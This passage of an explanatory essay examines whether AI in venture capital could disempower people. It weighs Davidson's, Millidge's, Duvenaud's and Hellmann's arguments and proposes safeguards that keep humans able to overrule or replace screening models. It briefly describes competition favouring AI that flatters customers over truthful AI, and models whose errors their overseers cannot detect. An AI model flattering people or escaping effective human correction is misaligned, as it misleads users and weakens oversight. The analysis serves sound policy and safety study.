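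Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, around 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. People adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more resources. Some sensible investors keep their share by using AI they know is imperfect, but they are a shrinking minority.

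He also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That may be less true in venture capital than elsewhere, because the evidence arrives late. If a screening model rejects the best new companies, the firm may have invested the whole fund before its results reveal the mistake. A review of rejected companies could reveal it sooner, but the firm would have to do the review before it had proof of a problem.

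### Why ownership may not be enough

Davidson's objection assumes that owners can get good advice and use it to protect their interests. His critics question this in several ways.

**Owners may miss the new wealth or misjudge it.** *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) compares today's capital owners with landowners before the Industrial Revolution. The landowners had money and political connections, but most of the growth went to factories and railways that other people built. Owners today could spread their money across the whole economy, but this is difficult because much of the growth happens in young private companies. Someone whose pension fund is a limited partner may own a little of such a company, but through a long chain of intermediaries and with no control over it. Founders also know more than investors about what their companies are worth,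 and can keep some of the gains for themselves.

Suppose the existing owners hold an entire economy worth 100. It grows to 1,000, with 800 of that in new companies, and the existing owners get 30% of the new companies. They now have 440, made up of 200 in the old companies and 240 in the new ones. They are more than four times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100% to 44%. This would be relative disempowerment without any absolute loss.

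The example doesn't specify who gets the other 56%. During the Industrial Revolution it was other people, and today it would largely be founders and employees. People as a whole would lose out only if AI systems could own assets, or if companies run by AI stopped serving their shareholders. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to AI owning capital, since an owner can let an AI make money for her without supervising it. One commenter on Millidge's post adds that if people had well-aligned, competitive AI, they would have no information disadvantage against unaligned AI and would probably keep most of the capital.

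Access to advice may also matter less than access to investments. *How large language models incorporate venture capital into investor portfolios* (2026) finds that models recommend putting more money into venture capital when the client is an accredited investor, someone regulators allow to buy riskier private investments, usually because of wealth. The advice may be sensible for each client, but it would still give richer people a larger stake in new companies. The study also suggests that models could help ordinary investors build portfolios with similar risks and returns, though similar returns wouldn't give them any say over startups.

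**Ownership may become more concentrated.** *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that talent is surprisingly hard to buy with money today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had less funding for most of its history, but far outperformed Blue Origin. If AI could do the work of the best engineers, a rich investor could simply buy more AI.

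That would weaken founders in particular. An investor now has to leave a talented founder a large share of her company because the money is useless without her. If an AI system could run the company just as well, the investor could keep that share. People with ability but no money would then lose one of their few ways to influence which technologies exist.

**The most profitable investments may not be good for people.** Duvenaud makes this argument in an interview released in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He expects investors to ask why they should put money into education and other human capital if fully automated alternatives bring higher returns. He says that states have treated their citizens well largely because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

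Even perfectly loyal advisers might not prevent this. Suppose there are 1,000 pension funds of equal size, and each can invest in either a training company or an automation company. Choosing automation earns a fund an extra $3 million but costs workers $5 million in wages. That loss is spread evenly across the members of all 1,000 funds, so the fund's own members lose only $5,000. An adviser who cares only about those members will correctly recommend automation. But if all the funds choose it, each fund's members gain $3 million and lose $5 million.

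The advisers could warn everyone about this result, but no single fund could avoid it by refusing, so the funds would need an agreement or a law. Davidson expects coordination to be fairly easy because a few governments and AI companies matter most, and AI could help them negotiate. Duvenaud agrees that good AI advice is the best reason for hope. But he points out that countries have seen wars coming and still failed to prevent them. He also doubts that governments would let citizens use AI that could organise effective resistance to the state.

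*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that companies and states pursue their own goals, so giving every person a loyal AI helps only slightly. For example, a pension fund member's AI might recommend a different investment policy, but the fund and the companies it invests in would have AI advisers too.

Duvenaud considers the economic part of the argument unsettled. In highlights published by his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, he says people could plausibly keep collecting a small share of a machine economy's output forever, but he worries that their property rights would depend on institutions they neither ran nor understood. Despite his doubts about the economic part, he puts the overall chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%, according to Wiblin's summary.

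### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who discuss AI and investment often treat several different changes as one. *Human empowerment in an AI society* separates three kinds of disempowerment: a few people gain power over everyone else, competition traps everyone in a result nobody wanted, or human influence in general declines. A more hopeful possibility in capital allocation is that more founders get access to money.

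| Outcome | What it would mean | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Control passes to models | Models determine who gets money, and people can't effectively overrule them | Automatic rejections, the few funds in which a model chooses, and people's tendency to follow AI advice in the MIT Solve experiment |
| Control concentrates in fewer people | A small group of fund managers, company heads or AI providers decides for everyone else | Five venture firms raised 73.1% of new American venture capital in the first quarter of 2026 |
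| More founders get access | People without contacts or elite degrees can raise money | Crumling's finding that data-driven firms invest more outside their usual networks |
| Money drifts in a direction nobody chose | Each investor acts sensibly, but together they produce a result that none of them wanted | Bonelli's shift towards familiar businesses, and the similar mistakes that different language models make |

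The evidence for concentration is the strongest, because it comes from records of who raised money. But it shows little about how much AI contributed to the change. A few investors already made most of the profits in venture capital before language models existed, and large funds have advantages besides AI.

Models could still make concentration easier. Hellmann and colleagues mention venture firms that a single general partner runs without staff. If she sets the model's goals, understands its mistakes and can replace it, the model increases her power. If she can't tell when it is wrong, some of that power passes to the model or to the company that supplies it.

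Wider access for founders can happen alongside any of the other outcomes. A firm might use one model to find startups in hundreds of towns that its partners have never visited. More founders would get a chance at funding, but the same few people would control the money, and they might all pass over the same unusual technology.

Drift is the hardest to demonstrate, because researchers would have to know what investors wanted as well as what they funded. It also needs a different remedy, because replacing greedy or careless investors wouldn't help if competition pushed their successors to make the same choices. *Human empowerment in an AI society* says that escaping such traps "requires better coordination, not better morals".

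### The opposite forecast

Hellmann and colleagues expect human abilities to become more valuable in venture capital as AI spreads. They reason that when every firm has similar tools, finding a promising startup no longer gives anyone much of an advantage, because investors who subscribe to the same databases get the same alerts. The startup then receives several offers and its founders can choose among them, which shifts power from investors to founders.

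Firms then have to compete in other ways, and Hellmann and colleagues think the decisive advantages will be conviction, gut feeling and relationships with people who can help a company. They cite research on "championing" rules, which let a single partner make an early investment without majority support, and a study of venture competitions at MIT, in which the startups that judges disagreed about did better. Both suggest that one person's strong belief can be more useful than a consensus, and a model that predicts the average opinion would miss this.

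Boukema (2026), in *AI can help VCs win the hottest deals*, is less sure that venture capital is special. He describes a dinner at which partners from several funds agreed that AI would transform law and accounting but insisted that their own work was too human. Boukema accepts that some of their resistance is justified. As head of data at the venture firm Dawn Capital, he has a professional interest in greater use of AI, and the partners have an interest too, in believing that they can't be replaced.

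The forecast is also conditional, since Hellmann and colleagues expect firms' AI capabilities to converge if there are no further fundamental advances in the technology. If models learn to judge founders or run companies, the forecast may not hold. The shift of power towards founders would be especially doubtful, because investors would need founders less.

Several findings would count against the forecast:

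- Highly automated funds match or beat similar funds led by people over a full ten-year life, while leading their own deals. A fund that follows earlier human investors can't settle the matter, because it depends on their judgement.
- Investments that partners champion against a model's advice earn less than the model's own choices, even after counting the rare huge successes.
- Founders with several equally good offers stop preferring the investors with better contacts.

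Researchers could study founders' choices within months, whereas the returns will take years.

Even if the forecast is right, humans could still lose influence. Suppose ten firms' models all pick the same 20 startups out of 10,000. The firms then compete to invest in those 20, and the partners with the best networks win. Personal relationships would determine which firm gets each deal, but only among startups the models had already selected. Human abilities could therefore be worth more to venture firms than ever while having less effect on which technologies get funded.

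### Keeping the power to change course

Legal duties seem to do little to keep people in charge of venture capital. Two of Hellmann and colleagues' interviewees said that some regulated settings require documented human sign-off on investments, but the study doesn't identify the rules. It also notes that venture capital is less closely regulated than other parts of finance, which leaves firms relatively free to adopt AI. Demands from limited partners are probably a stronger constraint, but the partners can drop them at any time. Company law can require directors to be human, as Kazakhstan's does, but this doesn't ensure that they understand what they approve.

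Protecting people's ability to do without the model or replace it would be more useful than requiring a signature. Venture firms and their limited partners could try several safeguards:

- **Regular practice without the model.** A firm could have people do all the screening for one month a year. If they couldn't cope, the partners would find out before they urgently needed to switch the model off.
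- **Permission that expires.** A firm could let a model reject companies automatically for three years, after which the power would lapse unless the partners renewed it. Carrying on would then require a decision.
- **A way out for limited partners.** A fund's contract could let them stop new investments if the firm gave a model more power than they had agreed to. It couldn't recover money that startups had already spent.
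- **A separate adviser.** Limited partners could use a different AI system, with different information, to check the fund's choices. This would help less if both systems made the same mistakes.
- **Public measurement.** Firms could report how much money they invest without human review and how many companies they reject that way. Wiblin's summary mentions a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much influence people are losing over time.

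Each safeguard sacrifices something. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that restrictions work much less well if only some institutions adopt them. A ban on automatic rejection would force a firm with 50,000 candidates to hire many more analysts or consider far fewer companies, which would benefit its rivals. A month of practice would sacrifice much less, so a single firm could adopt it even if no other firm did.
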